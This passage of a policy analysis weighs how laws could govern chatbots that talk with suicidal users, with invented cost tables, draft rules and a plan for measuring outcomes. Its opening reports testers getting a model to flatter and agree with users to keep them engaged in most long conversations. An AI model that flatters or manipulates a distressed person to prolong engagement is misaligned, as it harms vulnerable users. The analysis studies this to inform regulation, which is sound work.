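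Some evidence supports the worry about long conversations. Rein's team also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, behave badly. It did so in 18 of them, most often by flattering or agreeing with the user to keep them engaged. Most users don't try to make a chatbot behave badly, so the result is weak evidence of how often such failures happen, but a distressed person who talks to one for hours might draw out the same behaviour by accident.

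As drafted, AB 1988 had three serious weaknesses. It set no deadline for the human review, so an understaffed operator could have left someone in crisis facing a frozen screen for days. It also let the operator's policy include cancelling the user's account. And because the first warning would tell users that another such message would end the conversation, some would probably stop mentioning suicide and keep talking.

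On this evidence, a chatbot should usually keep talking to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts, while refusing to explain methods and helping them reach a person. Pausing the chat is easier to defend late in a long conversation, provided a person takes over within minutes.

### Five ways to comply

An operator could comply with a rule like California's in at least five ways:

- It could show a hotline message and leave the model's replies unchanged.
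- It could show the message and then end the conversation.
- It could show the message and continue with a supportive conversation, using a protocol written with clinicians.
- It could hand the conversation to a person.
- It could exclude users who seem risky, by barring minors and closing the account of any adult whose message the detector flags.

The table compares these for the invented operator with 200 million messages a year. To keep the arithmetic simple, each of the 100,000 messages about suicide comes from a different person, and minors send a fifth of all messages. "Abandoned" means that the chatbot ended the conversation or shut the person out before anyone took over, or never offered a way to reach someone. Costs include lost sales. All the figures are invented.

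| Response | Yearly cost ($ million) | Harmful replies | People abandoned | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message, replies unchanged | 0.1 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Message, then stop | 1.2 | 200 | 95,000 | 200,000 |
| Message, then supportive conversation | 4 | 800 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Handover to a person | 15 | 300 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Exclusion | 13 | 160 | 96,000 | 160,000, plus everything minors used it for |

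Stopping prevents nearly all the harmful replies, because the model sends no more replies to the people the detector catches. The remaining 200 go to some of the 5,000 people the detector misses.

Handover looks best for someone in immediate danger, but it is expensive because staff must also handle false alarms. At ChatGPT's scale, if a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each of 1.35 million people a week, OpenAI would need about 8,400 full-time reviewers for the real cases alone. An operator could save money by transferring everyone to a public crisis line, but the line would bear the cost and callers might wait longer.

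A cheaper form of handover relies on people the user already knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend, relative or carer, whom the company may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. The feature can't help users who haven't nominated anyone, who may be the most isolated.

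### Three drafts of the rule

A legislature could write the rule in any of these three ways.

> **Rule A.** When a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the operator shall display the contact details of a crisis service.

> **Rule B.** The operator shall pay a penalty for every reply that encourages suicide or self-harm or explains how to carry it out.

> **Rule C.** No operator may offer a chatbot that fails an independent test written by clinicians. A chatbot fails if it gives a reply of the kind described in Rule B in more than 1% of test conversations, or abandons the user in more than 5%. Refusing to explain methods does not count as abandonment.

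The next table shows what each response would cost the operator under each rule, in millions of dollars a year. Under Rule B, the operator expects to pay $2,000 for each harmful reply, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices it.

| Response | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message, replies unchanged | **0.1** | 8.1 | Fails |
| Message, then stop | 1.2 | **1.6** | Fails |
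| Message, then supportive conversation | 4 | 5.6 | **4** |
| Handover to a person | 15 | 15.6 | 15 |
| Exclusion | 13 | 13.3 | Fails |

Rule A leads the operator to add the message and change nothing else. SB 243 works much like Rule A if the operator reads it narrowly, but its vague duty to prevent suicide content gives a more cautious operator a reason to stop the conversation.

Under Rule B, the operator's cheapest option is to end conversations with distressed users. A higher penalty would not help, because ending a conversation produces fewer harmful replies than continuing it supportively, so each increase makes ending it more attractive. The operator would switch to supportive conversations only if ending them lost it more than $5 million a year in sales, and distressed people are a small share of its customers.

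Rule C makes the supportive conversation cheapest, but compared with stopping, it leads to 600 more harmful replies as well as 92,000 fewer abandoned people. Stopping would be better if one harmful reply did more than about 150 times as much damage as one abandonment. Nobody has measured how the two compare. A legislator who thinks the ratio is higher than that should tighten the 1% limit before dropping the limit on abandonment, because an operator can meet a tighter limit by improving its replies or handing more people over.

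Rule C also does not stop operators from barring minors, who then do not appear in the test results. If the new duties under Adam's Law cost an operator more than its young users bring in, it can shut them out and still pass. The legislature could not easily prevent this without forcing companies to serve children, but it could at least monitor how many are shut out.

The test has to cover the product as people use it. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk mental health conversations, recommends evaluating the model version, its standing instructions and its reasoning setting together. Otherwise an operator could submit a careful version for testing and sell a cheaper one. The test should also include long conversations. In DistressBench the models scored 74.2% on single exchanges but 68.5% on longer conversations, most of which had three user messages.

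### Planning the review

Suppose California adopted Rule C, effective July 1, 2028. The regulator would need a year of measurements before that date, starting no earlier than July 2027, when the new duties towards children begin. It should also save a smaller sample from before the bill is introduced, because operators may change their products as soon as the rule looks likely to pass.

SB 243's reports can't supply this baseline. The first will cover 2026, when the law was already in force, and its only number will be a count of referrals. That count could rise because more users were in distress, because the detector improved, or because the operator began showing the message to everyone who seemed sad. The statute also limits reports to the listed items, so the office couldn't demand more through them unless the legislature amended the law. An earlier version of the bill included regular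 independent audits.

Other states make a poor comparison group, because a large operator facing many similar laws may well use one crisis protocol nationwide. Tobey and colleagues list companion chatbot laws already in effect in New York, California and Hawaii, and nine more that start in 2027. The regulator should check whether an operator uses the same protocol everywhere by sending the same messages from accounts in different states.

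A phased introduction would give better evidence. Each large operator could move a randomly chosen half of its Californian accounts to the new response three months before the deadline, and the rest at the deadline. Any difference between the two groups during those months would be due to the new response or to chance. An ethics committee should approve the plan and have the power to stop it early.

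**Figures.** The regulator should receive these from each operator every quarter, without users' names:

- how many conversations the detector flagged, and whether each continued, ended or went to a person
- how long people waited for a handover, and how many left before anyone answered
- how many accounts the operator closed and how many people it barred, by age group
- clinicians' ratings of a random sample of flagged conversations, showing how many were false alarms, contained a harmful reply or abandoned the user
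- an estimate of how many distressed users the detector missed

The last figure is the hardest to produce. In the invented example, the detector misses 5,000 messages among almost 200 million that it doesn't flag, so a clinician reading those at random would find about one miss in every 40,000 messages. The operator would need a second, much more sensitive detector to pick out likely misses for clinicians to read.

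To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful replies from 2% to 1%, the regulator would need enough flagged conversations to include about 2,300 genuine disclosures from before the rule and as many from after it. At least two clinicians should rate each one, because clinicians in OpenAI's reviews agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

The regulator should publish in advance which results would trigger a change to the rule, so that neither it nor the operators can explain away an unwelcome result. It might suspend the limit on abandonment if harmful replies rose by more than half, since operators would then be keeping people talking without making the replies safe. It might revise the rule if more than 5% of people in the real sample were still abandoned despite good test results, because operators would have learned to pass the test. It might also revise the rule if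 operators serving more than a tenth of the state's users withdrew or barred minors.

**Timing.** A first check after six months would be early enough to catch a rise in harmful replies. The full review should come at about 18 months, to give operators time to correct early mistakes and submit at least one new model. If it came much later, the results would be hard to use because most of the baseline models would no longer be on sale.

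### What the regulator could not learn

These data could not show whether the rule saved lives. Suppose a state has 4,000 suicides a year, chatbots contribute to 40 of them, and the rule prevents half of those. Random variation would move the yearly total by about 60 in either direction, so a fall of 20 could not be distinguished from chance. Even if nothing else changed, the regulator would need more than 150 years of data from before the rule, and as many from after it, to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

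The regulator also could not reliably identify which users had been in the most danger. According to *K-Bench*, clinicians agreed less about how severe a risk was than about whether there was one, and no existing method predicts an individual's suicidal behaviour precisely enough. An operator could therefore report that it had handed over everyone at "high risk", and no one could tell whether it had chosen the right people.

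The operator would also not know most of what happens after the conversation. The operator of a general-purpose chatbot may know that someone tapped the hotline link, but usually can't confirm that they received support. A fall in flagged messages might mean that users feel better, or that they have learned to avoid the words that bring up the hotline message. People the operator had barred would not appear in its data.

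A study that followed consenting users for several months through surveys and health records could answer some of these questions. It could also test whether long supportive conversations make people more dependent on the chatbot, a harm that Rule C would encourage. But participants would probably differ from those who talk to a chatbot because they don't want anyone else to know.
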